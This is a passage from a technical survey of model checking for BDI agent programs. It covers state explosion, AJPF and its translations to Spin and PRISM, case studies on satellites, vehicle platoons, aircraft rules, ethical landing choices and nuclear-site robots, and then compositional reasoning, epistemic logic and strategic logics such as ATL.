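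These numbers multiply when plans contain goals of their own. One of their examples has three levels of goals. Every goal has two plans, and every plan above the lowest level contains two further goals and three actions. The program is not big, with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. Without recovery from failure, it has 128 successful runs and 614 failed ones. With recovery, it has about 6.3 × 10¹² successful runs and 1.8 × 10¹³ failed ones, and a tester who ran a million every second would need about nine months to cover them all.

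The count assumes that both plans for a goal are always applicable, but guards in a real program would often prevent this. Covering every run is also a far stricter standard than testers normally apply. Winikoff's 2017 paper *BDI agent testability revisited* uses a weaker requirement, that the tests take every branch at least once. This takes at most one test per branch, so the example needs at most a few hundred tests instead of trillions. But these tests can miss faults that only a combination of events triggers.

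A model checker also avoids going through all 10¹³ runs, because it stores states, and two runs that leave the agent with the same beliefs, goals and remaining plans lead to the same state. If the agent's data keeps no record of failed attempts, the four successful ways of achieving the small goal all end in one state, and the checker explores what follows only once. But if the agent records every failed attempt as a belief, the states remain separate and much of this advantage is lost.

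### Keeping the number of branches down

Percepts multiply the work in the same way. Ten yes-or-no percepts give 1,024 (2¹⁰) branches after one action and over a million after two. Many of those branches lead to states that the checker has already visited, but it has to run the reasoning cycle to find that out.

This step is the slow part of AJPF. For a program in which two robots collect and burn garbage, Dennis and colleagues report exploring 23,655 states in nine hours, or about 1.4 seconds per state. At that rate, exploring the 1,024 branches from a single state would take 23 minutes. JPF had become much faster by the time they published, but more speed allows only a few more percepts, because each one doubles the number of branches.

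The most direct remedy is to restrict which combinations of percepts can occur. If the ten percepts are possible positions of one robot and the sensor reports exactly one position at a time, there are ten branches instead of 1,024. This assumes that the sensor never reports two positions or none.

Slicing removes the parts of the program that cannot affect the property. If a property concerns only the battery, a plan for pointing the camera may be irrelevant, as long as it doesn't use power or delay recharging. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues use a slicing algorithm that preserves the truth of the property being checked. Dennis, Fisher and Webster had not yet tried it in AJPF. A slice is good only for the property it was made for, so each new property may need a new slice.

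Abstraction gives the agent fewer and coarser percepts. A distance sensor with a hundred possible readings creates a hundred branches, but only two remain if another component converts the reading to "safe" or "not safe". The agent's program has to be written for the coarser percept, and someone has to verify the component that computes it.

AJPF finds the agent's next state by executing Java code, so it handles the 1,024 combinations of percepts one at a time. Symbolic checking could represent them all with one formula, but AJPF has no such formula. Bounded checking ignores runs beyond a set length and is useful mainly for finding mistakes early in development.

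Yang and Holvoet (2024) use another shortcut in *Model Checking of vGOAL*. vGOAL is a language for specifying the decisions of autonomous systems, and they consider robots that each have a long list of deliveries to make. They first check each robot alone and then all the robots together with one delivery each, in every combination. With three robots and two kinds of delivery, that makes eight small joint checks. Their theorem guarantees that any error found this way is a real error in the full system, but the full system may still contain errors if the checks find none.

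### Checking a translation

AJPF checks the program itself, but only if the agent later runs on the same interpreter. Dennis and colleagues compare choosing an interpreter to choosing a C compiler, since all interpreters for a language should follow the same rules. They admit that the standard interpreters are often faster and more up to date than the ones written for AJPF. They also had not proved that their GOAL interpreter, which handles some constructs differently, is equivalent to the language's published definition. A team that verifies its agent on one interpreter and deploys it on another needs further evidence that the two behave alike.

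Before AJPF, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues translated agents written in AgentSpeak, another BDI language, into Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. The translator turns each plan into a Promela procedure and stores beliefs, events and messages in queues of limited length. The user must set nine limits in advance, such as the maximum number of beliefs or unfinished plans an agent can have. If a run exceeds a limit, the check stops with an error instead of skipping the run. The translator doesn't support some AgentSpeak features, and the result holds for the real agent only if the translation is faithful.

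The same group also translated the agents into Java and checked them with JPF. For one property of the garbage robots, Spin took 66 seconds to search 333,413 states, and JPF took almost 19 hours to search 236,946. AJPF's nine-hour run checked the same property. It searched about a tenth as many states as plain JPF but was still hundreds of times slower than Spin, which compiles the model and the search into a fast C program.

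The garbage robots failed one property, which required that whenever the collecting robot believes there is garbage at its location, there will eventually be garbage at the incinerator. Bordini and colleagues had expected this to be true. In the counterexample, the collecting robot drops the last piece at the incinerator and the second robot burns it at once. The collecting robot has not yet updated its beliefs, so it still believes there is garbage at its location, but there will never be garbage at the incinerator again. The robots have done their job correctly, but the property is wrong because it doesn't allow for a belief that is one step out of date.

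Another approach is to build the checker on the language's own interpreter, as Jongmans and colleagues did for GOAL in 2010. The interpreter generates the states, so the checker examines the program itself and needs no translation. According to Yang and Holvoet, this checker was faster than AJPF and a third tool on a simple block-stacking problem. But it had been tried only on single agents and lacked the usual techniques for reducing the number of states.

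vGOAL combines an interpreter with established model checkers. Its translator uses the interpreter's decision procedure to generate a graph of states and passes the graph to NuSMV, or to Storm if the question involves probabilities. Yang and Holvoet prove that the algorithm produces a graph equivalent to the meaning of the vGOAL specification, in the sense that each can match every step of the other and the same facts hold in the matching states. The proof is about the algorithm on paper, not the code of the translator.

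They tried it on a warehouse with three mobile robots. When each robot made one delivery from the same pick-up station, the graph had 1,799 states and took 90 seconds to generate. With three deliveries each, it had 45,743 states and took nearly seven hours. NuSMV then checked two properties in 24 minutes. So the established checkers are fast, but generating the graph for them still takes most of the time.

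The same is true when AJPF exports its graph. As it explores the program, AJPF numbers the states and records which of the relevant beliefs, goals and actions hold in each. Dennis, Fisher and Webster wrote a program that turns this record into input for Spin. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, an early version of their work, claimed that this made checking more efficient, but the later paper finds that for a single property the export tends to be slightly slower. In their test on a program that coordinates satellites, Spin needed at most 24 seconds, after AJPF had spent between 11 and 22 minutes generating the graph. Exporting saves time when people check several properties on the same graph. Spin also handled a long property for which AJPF could not build the automaton.

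Exporting the graph has disadvantages too. AJPF normally stops following a path once the event required by a liveness property has occurred, but a graph used to check many properties has to be complete. If the result is to support certification, two tools also have to be assessed instead of one.

| Route | What the checker searches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF | The program, run by a Java interpreter | A great deal of Java code to execute for each state |
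| AgentSpeak to Spin | A translation of the program | Fixed limits, and a translation that has to be trusted |
| GOAL's interpreter | The program, run by GOAL's interpreter | Few means of reducing the number of states; tried on single agents only |
| vGOAL to NuSMV or Storm | A graph generated by the interpreter's decision procedure | Hours of graph generation for three robots |
| AJPF to Spin or PRISM | A graph recorded while the program runs | Generation as slow as before, and a second tool to assess |

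### Putting probabilities on the branches

The best reason to export a graph may be that other checkers can check properties that AJPF cannot. AJPF does not distinguish a radar that misses one aircraft in ten from one that misses one in a million. Both can fail, so a property that requires the radar to work is false in either case.

To get around this, Dennis, Fisher and Webster let the environment model attach a probability to each option in a random choice. When the program runs normally, it picks one option according to these probabilities. During a check, AJPF explores all the options and labels the graph's arrows with their probabilities. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then reads the graph as a Markov chain.

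For the aircraft with a radar that is 90% reliable, PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that it evades whenever there is a collision to avoid. It calculated 0.9 again for a larger program that had an air traffic controller as a second agent and 22 plans across the two agents. These results are reassuring about the export, but we learn nothing new about the aircraft from them because 0.9 was the radar reliability given as input. The method would be more useful where several unreliable sensors and actions affect one another and nobody can work out the answer by inspection.

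vGOAL was designed with such questions in mind, and a specification can include the probability that each action succeeds. To turn the graph into a Markov chain, the translator multiplies the probabilities of the actions in each step, counts an action without a stated probability as 1, and then rescales the figures so that the arrows leaving each state add up to 1. If a robot can choose between two actions and nobody has given a probability for either, each of them ends up with a probability of one half.

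That is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose one action leads to a failure with probability 0.02 and the other with probability 0.2. The Markov chain gives an overall risk of 0.11, whereas a Markov decision process would leave the choice open and give a maximum risk of 0.2.

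## What have such checks found in practice?

The best evidence comes from a program that lets small satellites fly in formation with little help from the ground. Dennis and colleagues did not originally write it with verification in mind, and they checked it only after they had finished and tested it. A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in roughly 90 minutes, and a ground station can see it for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass. If a fuel line breaks at any other time, the satellite has to respond without help from the ground.

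### From fuel pressure to beliefs

The software on each satellite has four parts. The physical engine contains the feedback controllers that operate the thrusters. The continuous engine does numerical work, such as calculating a path to a position in the formation. The reasoning engine is a BDI agent, written in Gwendolen, which makes the decisions. The abstraction engine translates between this agent and the other two parts. For example, when the pressure in a fuel line drops, the abstraction engine records the belief "thruster x is broken", so the agent never has to process the pressure reading.

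This design also makes the agent easier to check. Everything the agent learns about its own satellite passes through the abstraction engine, so Dennis and colleagues could read the possible percepts off that engine's code. They found four kinds:

- the satellite is close to a certain position
- a certain thruster is broken
- a certain thruster is using a certain fuel line
- a plan for reaching a certain position is available

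The continuous engine generates a new name for each plan, which could have produced an unlimited number of percepts. But the agent passes the name on without examining it, so one placeholder name was enough.

Before the check, the team had tested the program in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent broke pieces of hardware at chosen moments, and in a laboratory, where people pushed physical model satellites off course.

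### What the satellite check found

The simplest check covers one satellite that must take the middle position in a line, with no breakages and no messages. It assumes that requested plans arrive and succeed. The later checks add broken thrusters, or replace the single satellite with a leader that assigns positions to four followers. The states in the table belong to the combined graph of program and property.

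| Agent and situation | What it will do or believe, under the stated assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, nothing breaks | Eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may break | Eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| One satellite, only thruster x may break | Eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
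| Follower, line formation | Eventually believes it has reported to the leader | 472 | 3 min 34 s |
| Leader, line formation | Eventually believes the line is complete | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader, line formation | Never believes it has put two satellites in the same position | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Leader, changing formations | Eventually believes the square is complete | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s |
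| Leader, changing formations | After a square, eventually believes a line is complete | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Checking time depends on more than the number of states. The last check took about 1.2 seconds per state, four times as long per state as the check with three breakable thrusters. Dennis and colleagues explain that AJPF generates new states more slowly when the agent has to do a lot of logical inference.

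The most useful results were the failures along the way, which exposed situations that the agent's plans did not cover. In one, the satellite received a report that a thruster had just broken after it had already abandoned its manoeuvre because of a thruster failure. In another, the agent had repaired a thruster and then received a report that it was broken again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases, which neither simulation nor laboratory testing had revealed.

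Fisher and colleagues found another fault in their satellite agent when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite always eventually gets onto its path. Gas escaping from a broken fuel line can push the satellite off its path, and the agent then has to switch fuel lines and calculate a way back. If a message arrives during this process telling the satellite to take up a different position, the agent's goals and plans can interact so that it tries to move to two places at once. They found several similar bugs in the same way.

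A tester with a gremlin could probably have produced any of these situations, but would first have had to think of them. The model checker tries them all, so nobody has to pick out the interesting ones in advance. The study doesn't include the number of faults or the amount of earlier testing, so we can't tell how many of the faults longer testing would have found.

The published formula for one of the safety properties contains a mistake. The property is described as meaning that the leader never believes it has assigned satellite 1 to two positions at once, but the formula only requires that if satellite 1 is on the left, it isn't *both* in the middle and on the right. A leader that assigned it to the left and the middle would pass. Replacing "and" with "or" would correct this. If the checker received the formula as printed, the result is weaker than described.

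### Which inputs were left out

Even a check of "every combination of percepts" covers only the percepts that the researchers list, and Dennis and colleagues had to keep their list short. With no breakages, the satellite has two percepts, which gives four combinations after each action. With three breakable thrusters, it has eight percepts and 256 combinations. A position can have eight values, including "none", but each check of a single satellite allowed only "middle". Allowing all eight values in the two percepts that mention a position would add 14 percepts and raise the number of combinations to over four million.

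The thruster checks allowed reports that a thruster was using its first fuel line, but not reports that it was using its second. They therefore don't cover an agent that switches lines and then receives confirmation that the second is in use, which is what should happen after a repair.

In the strongest result about repairs, Dennis and colleagues proved that the satellite reaches its position even if thruster x breaks, provided that switching fuel lines always works and no break forces the satellite to give up. The proof also assumes that the other two thrusters cannot break. They wanted to cover breaks in all three, but the automaton for that property was too large to build in a reasonable time.

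The checks of the leader and follower leave out thruster failures, corrupted messages, and messages from unknown or malicious agents. The leader's results also assume that every satellite eventually reports that it is in position. A satellite with a thruster it can't repair would never send that report, so the proof doesn't apply when the leader would most need a good plan. Dennis and colleagues state the allowed inputs for each check, so readers can notice such gaps.

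### Cars that accelerate, overtake and join a platoon

Dennis and colleagues' cruise control had to obey a rule that Loos and colleagues had already proved safe with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid programs. Under this rule, the distance between two cars is safe if the car behind would stop short of the place where the car in front stops. The rule assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates as hard as possible for its whole reaction time and then brakes only gently.

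For example, suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second. If the car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² for its half-second reaction time and then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs about 111 metres to stop. The car in front can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs about 56 metres. The gap must therefore be more than 55 metres. The agent never does this calculation because it only receives the percept "safe".

The KeYmaera proof extends from two cars in one lane to any number of cars and lanes, so Dennis and colleagues also gave the agent plans for changing lane. The agent follows the British Highway Code, keeping to the left lane and moving right only to overtake. They proved that the car changes lane only when the agent believes the move is safe. In normal use, the report of a slower car ahead should arrive before the agent needs to brake, but the check allowed reports to arrive in any order. The agent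 passed, which shows that its overtaking plans don't lead it to break the safety rule.

Timing matters more in a platoon, a line of vehicles in which a human drives the leader and each of the others automatically follows the one in front. A vehicle that wants to join has to ask the leader, wait for the others to open a gap, and then change lane. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) gave each vehicle a BDI agent for these steps. They used AJPF to check, among other properties, that a vehicle that never believes it has received the leader's confirmation never begins to join. The agent verification took around 12 hours.

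This property only restricts runs in which no confirmation ever arrives, so on a single recorded drive it would permit a vehicle to change lane first and receive the confirmation afterwards. Verifying the property for arbitrary percepts rules this out, because the environment model always allows for the message never arriving. If the program could begin to join too early, there would also be a run with the same beginning in which the confirmation never came, and that run would violate the property.

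Checking one agent with AJPF took 12 hours, so Kamali and colleagues judged it infeasible to check the whole platoon that way. AJPF also can't express the time limits they needed, so they built a second model by hand from timed automata (transition systems with clocks) and checked it with Uppaal. In this model, a vehicle receives permission to join only after the vehicle ahead of it has made room. Dennis combines the AJPF and Uppaal results to conclude that a vehicle never begins to join until there is a gap for it.

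The timed model, however, contains simplified agents instead of the program itself. For example, it omits how an agent handles permission it never requested. An extension, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), adds reasoning about the space each vehicle needs to operate safely.

### Rules of the Air and choices between bad options

The pilot of an ordinary aircraft has to follow the Rules of the Air, so these rules are a natural source of properties for an agent that replaces the pilot. The agent that Fisher and colleagues describe taxis, takes off, navigates, avoids other aircraft and lands. According to Fisher and Dennis, it has 36 plans. A simulated sensor unit, navigation manager and air traffic controller supplied its information. The team translated three rules into formulas, and AJPF verified all three:

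- If the agent believes that an object is approaching head-on, it believes that its direction is to the right.
- If it believes that it is changing heading as part of navigation near an aerodrome, and doesn't believe it has other instructions, it doesn't believe that its direction is to the right.
- If it believes that it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance to taxi.

The formulas for avoidance and for turning near an aerodrome can conflict. Suppose the aircraft is making a normal turn near an aerodrome, without special instructions, when another aircraft approaches head-on. One formula requires the agent to believe that it is going right, and the other forbids this. Both can hold only if the agent never believes all these things about its situation at once, perhaps because it stops treating the turn as navigation when it starts to avoid a collision. Human pilots can be left to work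 out which rule comes first, but an agent's programmer has to decide in advance. Fisher and colleagues count finding inconsistencies in the rules among the method's benefits.

The taxiing formula requires only that the agent believe it has permission to taxi, whether or not it does. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that the three rules are a very small part of what a pilot has to follow.

Sometimes every available option breaks a rule. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes Ethan, an agent designed for this problem. In normal flight, Ethan uses plans that its developers have tested or verified. In an emergency, it gets new plans from a separate planner, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate. Planners are hard to verify, so the check covers only how Ethan chooses among the labelled plans.

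*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a test scenario in which an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its possible landing sites include an empty field, a public road and a field with overhead power lines, and the agent has a ranking of the principles at stake. The team checked the agent's behaviour for every combination of available plans and confirmed, for example, that it lands on a road only if no empty field is available. With four possible sites, there would be 15 combinations containing at least one. Exhaustive search is useful here because a ranking that looks sensible when all the sites are available might give an odd result when one is missing.

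As Fisher and Dennis state it, the property requires that if the chosen plan violates an ethical concern, every other available plan violates one at least as serious. This doesn't always single out the best plan. Suppose one plan would injure a person, and another would injure a person and also destroy a building. An agent that chose the second would still satisfy the property, because the first violates an equally serious concern. The ranking of concerns also ignores probability, so it can't be used to weigh a small risk to people against the certain loss of a building. And if the planner labels an occupied field as empty, the agent can land there without violating any concern it knows about.

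Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, checked a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions before choosing one. They proved that if the robot selects an action for which it predicts that a human will fall into a hole, it has predicted the same outcome for all its other actions.

### Robots for nuclear sites

More recent work concerns robots that inspect nuclear facilities, where radiation makes it dangerous to send people. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) report a completed check in *Safe-ROS*. Their four-wheeled robot uses navigation software from ROS, a widely used framework for connecting the parts of a robot's software. They leave the navigation unverified and add a separate BDI agent whose only duty is to stop the robot immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

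Benjumea and colleagues wrote this requirement in a restricted form of English that a tool can translate into temporal logic. They checked the agent with AJPF and used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify its integration with the rest of the system. Finally, they tried the whole system in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a laboratory. Because the agent has only one duty, its decisions don't need to be checked again when the navigation software changes, as long as the information the agent receives stays the same.

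The proof does not cover sensor data processing or message passing within ROS. It also does not establish whether 5 centimetres is enough room to stop. A robot that moves at half a metre per second and brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs all 5 centimetres, even if it reacts instantly. At a higher speed, it could hit the obstacle even if the agent obeyed the requirement.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* only proposes such checks. The October 2022 paper recommends a BDI agent for the main decisions and a separate component that explains them, with all the robot's information passing through both. Its example is a rover that measures radiation at a series of points in a nuclear waste store. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a certain point, and the agent would try out the instruction internally and report which rule prevents it. This test covers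 one instruction in one situation, whereas a model check would cover all instructions in all situations. The architecture is meant to allow both, but the paper lists implementing it as future work.

### Errors, size and use

The satellite agents' plans each worked on their own, but the faults all arose because the programmers had not considered what would happen if new information arrived after an abort, just after a repair, or in the middle of a recovery. Formalising the rules for the aircraft revealed a conflict in the requirements, which would have existed however well the program was written. The cruise control study mentions no faults in the agent, but it is useful because it shows that two kinds of proof can be combined.

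All these agents were small. The aircraft agent's 36 plans cover only basic flight, and the *Safe-ROS* agent has one requirement to meet. The largest satellite check took well over an hour, even though it had fewer than 17,000 states. General model checkers could already handle thousands of times as many in 2008. Small agents can still control large machines if other software reduces the sensor data to a few percepts.

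The evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Fisher, Dennis or both took part in all the completed studies described here, and their group developed AJPF. Nobody has compared the method with an equal amount of testing by an independent team.

None of the agents was in routine service. The satellite program ran in simulation and on laboratory models, the cruise control and the aircraft agent ran in simulation, and the nuclear robot ran in simulation and in a laboratory. The studies show that model checking can find real mistakes in prototype agents before anyone uses them, but they include no operating records, so they cannot show whether checked agents have fewer accidents.

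## How are several agents checked together?

Most of the checks described so far examined one agent at a time, even when the agent was one satellite in a formation or one vehicle in a platoon, because each added agent multiplies the number of states. To avoid this state explosion, verifiers can check each robot alone and combine the results using logic, or build a simplified model of the whole group. With a group model, they can also check what each agent knows about the others, and what some agents can bring about regardless of what the others do.

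### Joining separate checks

Dennis and colleagues gave their search robot a partner that lifts rubble. The searcher finds the human and sends the location to the lifter, which goes there and frees the human. They checked each robot alone, against arbitrary percepts and messages, and proved one property of each (slightly simplified here, with *s* for the searcher and *l* for the lifter):

1. If the searcher believes it has found the human, it eventually believes it has sent the message: □(B(s, found) → ◇B(s, sent)).
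2. If the lifter believes it has received the message, it eventually believes the human is free: □(B(l, received) → ◇B(l, free)).

To connect "sent" with "received", we assume that the lifter eventually receives whatever the searcher sends by radio: □(B(s, sent) → ◇B(l, received)). With this assumption, the three statements together imply that if the searcher believes it has found the human, it eventually believes it has sent the message, the lifter then eventually believes it has received the message, and the lifter eventually believes the human is free. So □(B(s, found) → ◇B(l, free)) holds for the pair. A theorem prover confirmed the argument.

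Dennis and colleagues could have checked both robots together, with the radio assumption written into the property. Checking them separately keeps the automaton and the search space smaller. If the lifter's program changes, only the lifter needs to be checked again.

The lifter in this proof concludes that the human is free because it has moved some rubble. A more careful lifter would keep lifting until its sensors show that the area is clear. But the second property fails for the careful lifter, since under arbitrary percepts its sensors may never show this. For this version, Dennis and colleagues proved only that if the lifter believes a human is at a certain place, it eventually intends to free the human or believes the human is free. To recover the original conclusion, they had to assume that a lifter with this intention eventually believes the rubble is clear. The first lifter's proof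 didn't need this assumption because its program already treated lifting as successful.

This style of proof is called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines its basic statement, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, to mean that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. In the simplest rule, if one component guarantees P under the assumption A, and the other guarantees A unconditionally, then the two together guarantee P.

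### When each robot waits for the other

Suppose the designers add a confirmation. The searcher now sends the location only after the lifter has announced that it is on its way, and the lifter announces this only after it has received the location. Each robot waits for the other, so neither ever sends anything. Yet each passes its own check. If the lifter makes its announcement, the searcher eventually sends the location, and if the searcher sends the location, the lifter eventually makes its announcement. Both statements are true because their conditions are never met. A careless verifier might use each statement to supply the condition of the other and wrongly conclude that the rescue takes place.

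*TaDA Live* (2019), a logic for proving that concurrent programs finish, rules out this mistake by arranging obligations in layers. A waiting component may rely on another component's obligation only if that obligation is in a lower layer than every obligation the waiting component holds. In the rescue, each robot's obligation would have to be below the other's, which is impossible, so the proof fails.

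Circular assumptions can be sound for safety properties. Suppose two robots each have half of a warehouse floor, and each guarantees to stay in its own half at the next step as long as the other has stayed in its half up to now. If both start in their own halves, both are still there after one step, so also after two, and so on. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses an induction of this kind for two controllers that depend on each other. The one-step delay is essential, because if each robot's guarantee depended on where the other was at the same step, both could cross at once without breaking their guarantees.

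The induction doesn't work for liveness, because a robot that promises to do something eventually can't break that promise at any particular step, so there is no first violation to rule out. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Stark proposed a rule for liveness promises that do not form a circle, and McMillan later found one for circular promises. More recently, *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) proved both one-way and circular rules for components whose probabilities contain unknown parameters. If each of two components meets its condition for some range of parameter values, the joint result holds where the ranges overlap. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) also has a circular rule, which restricts the actions that each assumption may mention.

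### What an agent knows

The searcher may believe that it has sent its message, but does it know that the lifter has received it? Logicians have a definition of knowledge that answers such questions without looking at anyone's beliefs. Halpern and Moses, in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, explain it in these steps:

- An agent's local state is all the data it has at a given moment.
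- A global state consists of the local states of all the agents and the state of their environment.
- A run gives the global state at each time, and a system is the set of all possible runs. An interpreted system also specifies which basic facts are true in each global state.
- Agent *i* knows φ at some time in a run, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true at every time in every run of the system at which *i* has the same local state.

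An agent knows whatever is true in every situation that it cannot distinguish from the present one using its data. The present situation is one of these, so an agent can never know something false. For a finite system, a checker can group the reachable global states by the agent's local state. Kᵢφ, which means that agent i knows φ, is true in a group if φ is true in every state in that group.

The standard example is the bit-transmission problem. A sender has a bit, 0 or 1, and wants to communicate it over a line that may lose any message. It sends the bit in every round until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver sends an acknowledgement in every round after it has received the bit. Halpern and Moses give a run in which the bit is 0 and the line loses the first message:

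| Time | Sender's data | Receiver's data | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bit 0, no acknowledgement | No bit | Only the sender knows the bit |
| 1 | Bit 0, no acknowledgement | No bit | No change |
| 2 | Bit 0, no acknowledgement | Bit 0 | The receiver knows the bit, but the sender doesn't know this |
| 3 | Bit 0, acknowledgement | Bit 0 | The sender knows that the receiver knows the bit |

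At time 2, the sender has the same data as in a run where the line also lost the second message. The receiver does not have the bit in that run, so the sender does not know whether the receiver has it. At time 3, the sender has an acknowledgement, which it can get only if the bit has arrived, so it knows that the receiver has the bit. The receiver never knows that the sender knows this, because the receiver's data would be the same if the line had lost every acknowledgement.

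### Knowledge and stored belief

Neither program in this example stores a statement such as "the receiver has the bit". The verifier works out what the sender knows from the set of possible runs, so a change in that set can change what the sender knows even if the program and its data stay the same. If the line always delivered messages in the round they were sent, the sender would know after one round that the bit had arrived, even without an acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses point out that, in general, an agent's local state alone is not enough to determine whether the agent knows something.

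A BDI agent's program, by contrast, consults its stored beliefs when it chooses a plan, so to check the agent's reasoning we have to check those beliefs. A designer may also find it useful to check the agent's knowledge, which shows whether the data it has would justify a decision, but the program need not use that knowledge to decide.

An agent can know something that it has no belief about. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) describes a robot on a track whose position sensor may be off by one in either direction. The robot has to stop at position 2, 3 or 4, and its program stops it as soon as the sensor shows 3 or more. A reading of 3 or more means that the robot has reached at least position 2, and at position 4 the reading cannot be below 3, so the robot never gets past 4. When it stops, it therefore knows that it is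 in the permitted region, even though its program only compares the sensor reading with 3.

An agent can also believe a statement p without knowing that p is true, like the warehouse robot whose faulty sensor reports a clear lane. If □(B p → p) holds, meaning that the agent believes p only when p is true, then the agent knows p whenever it believes p. The agent has the same belief in every state it cannot distinguish from the present one, so p is true in all of them.

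To establish □(B p → p) for a fact about the world, verifiers need a model of the world. If they assume that any percept can arrive at any time, the robot can receive the report "clear" while a forklift is in the lane, so it knows almost nothing about the lane. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) notes that MCMAS, an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems, takes a file that describes both the agents and their environment. Checking knowledge therefore requires the model of the world that Dennis and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

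Programmers can also write rules that depend directly on what an agent knows, but no program can follow some of these rules. Suppose messages always arrive after exactly five rounds. A sender that waits for an acknowledgement sends the bit ten times, and one that stops when it knows the receiver has the bit sends it five times. No program can follow a rule meant to save even more messages, which is to stop as soon as the sender knows that the receiver will *eventually* have the bit. If the sender is going to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so the rule forbids sending it. If it is never going to send the bit, the bit won't arrive, so the rule requires sending it. This rule stood in a textbook draft for several months before its authors noticed the problem, according to Halpern and Moses. Their solution is to have the sender stop when it believes that the bit would arrive even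 if it sent nothing more.

### What a group can ensure

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed, describes what agents can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have strategies that make φ true in every run that can result, whatever the agents outside A do. A strategy is a rule that tells an agent which action to choose in each situation. The underlying model is a game in which each agent chooses one of its available actions in every state, and these choices together determine the next state. If A is empty, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that φ holds in all runs.

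Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, describe two robots that carry an oxygen tank between three rooms arranged in a circle. One can move left or right and the other only left, and the tank moves only if they go the same way. From the salon, they can ensure that the tank reaches Bob, a man with a respiratory disorder, by going left twice, but this takes it across a warm balcony, where it shouldn't be. Galimullin and colleagues add operators to ATL that give actions to agents or take them away. If the second robot gains the ability to move right, the two can deliver the tank in one step. If the first robot also loses the ability to move left until the tank has reached Bob, they cannot take it to the balcony first.

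A formula of this kind describes what the robots could do with a suitable program, not what they will do with their current one. A BDI agent may be able to reach a goal but have no plan for reaching it.

ATL in its basic form also assumes that an agent's choice can depend on the complete state of the system, including facts the agent cannot see. Take a safe whose code is 1, 2 or 3, and an agent that doesn't know the code and has a single attempt:

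| The agent enters | Code is 1 | Code is 2 | Code is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| 2 | Stays locked | Opens | Stays locked |
| 3 | Stays locked | Stays locked | Opens |

Every column contains an action that opens the safe, so "the agent can ensure that the safe is open at the next step" is true in basic ATL, whatever the code is. But no row opens the safe in all three cases. The agent has the same data in each case, so it must enter the same number in all three, and it has no strategy it can follow that guarantees opening the safe.

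The solution is to change the definition of a strategy. *STV+AGR* (2022) defines a strategy as assigning actions to the agent's local states, and requires it to succeed from every state the agent cannot distinguish from the current one. Under this definition, the agent cannot ensure that the safe opens. This setting is called imperfect information, while basic ATL assumes perfect information.

What the agent can achieve also depends on its memory. With three attempts, it could try each number in turn if it remembers which ones it has tried. If its strategy is memoryless and its local state doesn't record its earlier attempts, it will enter the same number three times.

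### How hard these questions are

The cost of checking depends on what the agents can see and remember:

| Setting | Difficulty of model checking |
|---|---|
| Perfect information | Polynomial time in the size of the explicit model |
| Imperfect information, memoryless strategies | Complete for the class Δ₂ᵖ |
| Imperfect information, with memory of the whole history (perfect recall) | Undecidable |

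Galimullin and colleagues give the result for perfect information and report that model checking ATL with knowledge operators is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. Adding their operators for giving and removing actions changes neither result, but deciding whether a limited set of changes would make a formula true is NP-complete.

Polynomial time here means polynomial in the length of an explicit list of all the global states, and this list grows exponentially with the number of agents.

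Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that an algorithm could solve in polynomial time given instant answers to questions in NP. Testing whether one memoryless strategy works is quick, but there may be a huge number to test. An agent with 20 distinguishable situations and three actions in each has 3²⁰ such strategies, or about 3.5 billion.

With perfect recall, a strategy can depend on histories of any length, and no algorithm can give the right answer for every model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2011 proof of this by Dima and Tiplea, and later work on decidable cases. It may still be possible to check a particular system, but because of this result tool builders have to restrict the agents' memory, the models or the strategies.

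Assume-guarantee reasoning can reduce the computation needed here too. *STV+AGR* splits a group's goal into one goal for each member and checks each member against a simplified model of its surroundings. The main difficulty is finding assumptions that are weak enough to be true but strong enough to be useful. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) provides two proof schemes for agents that act at different times and have imperfect information.

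### Strategy logic and the available tools

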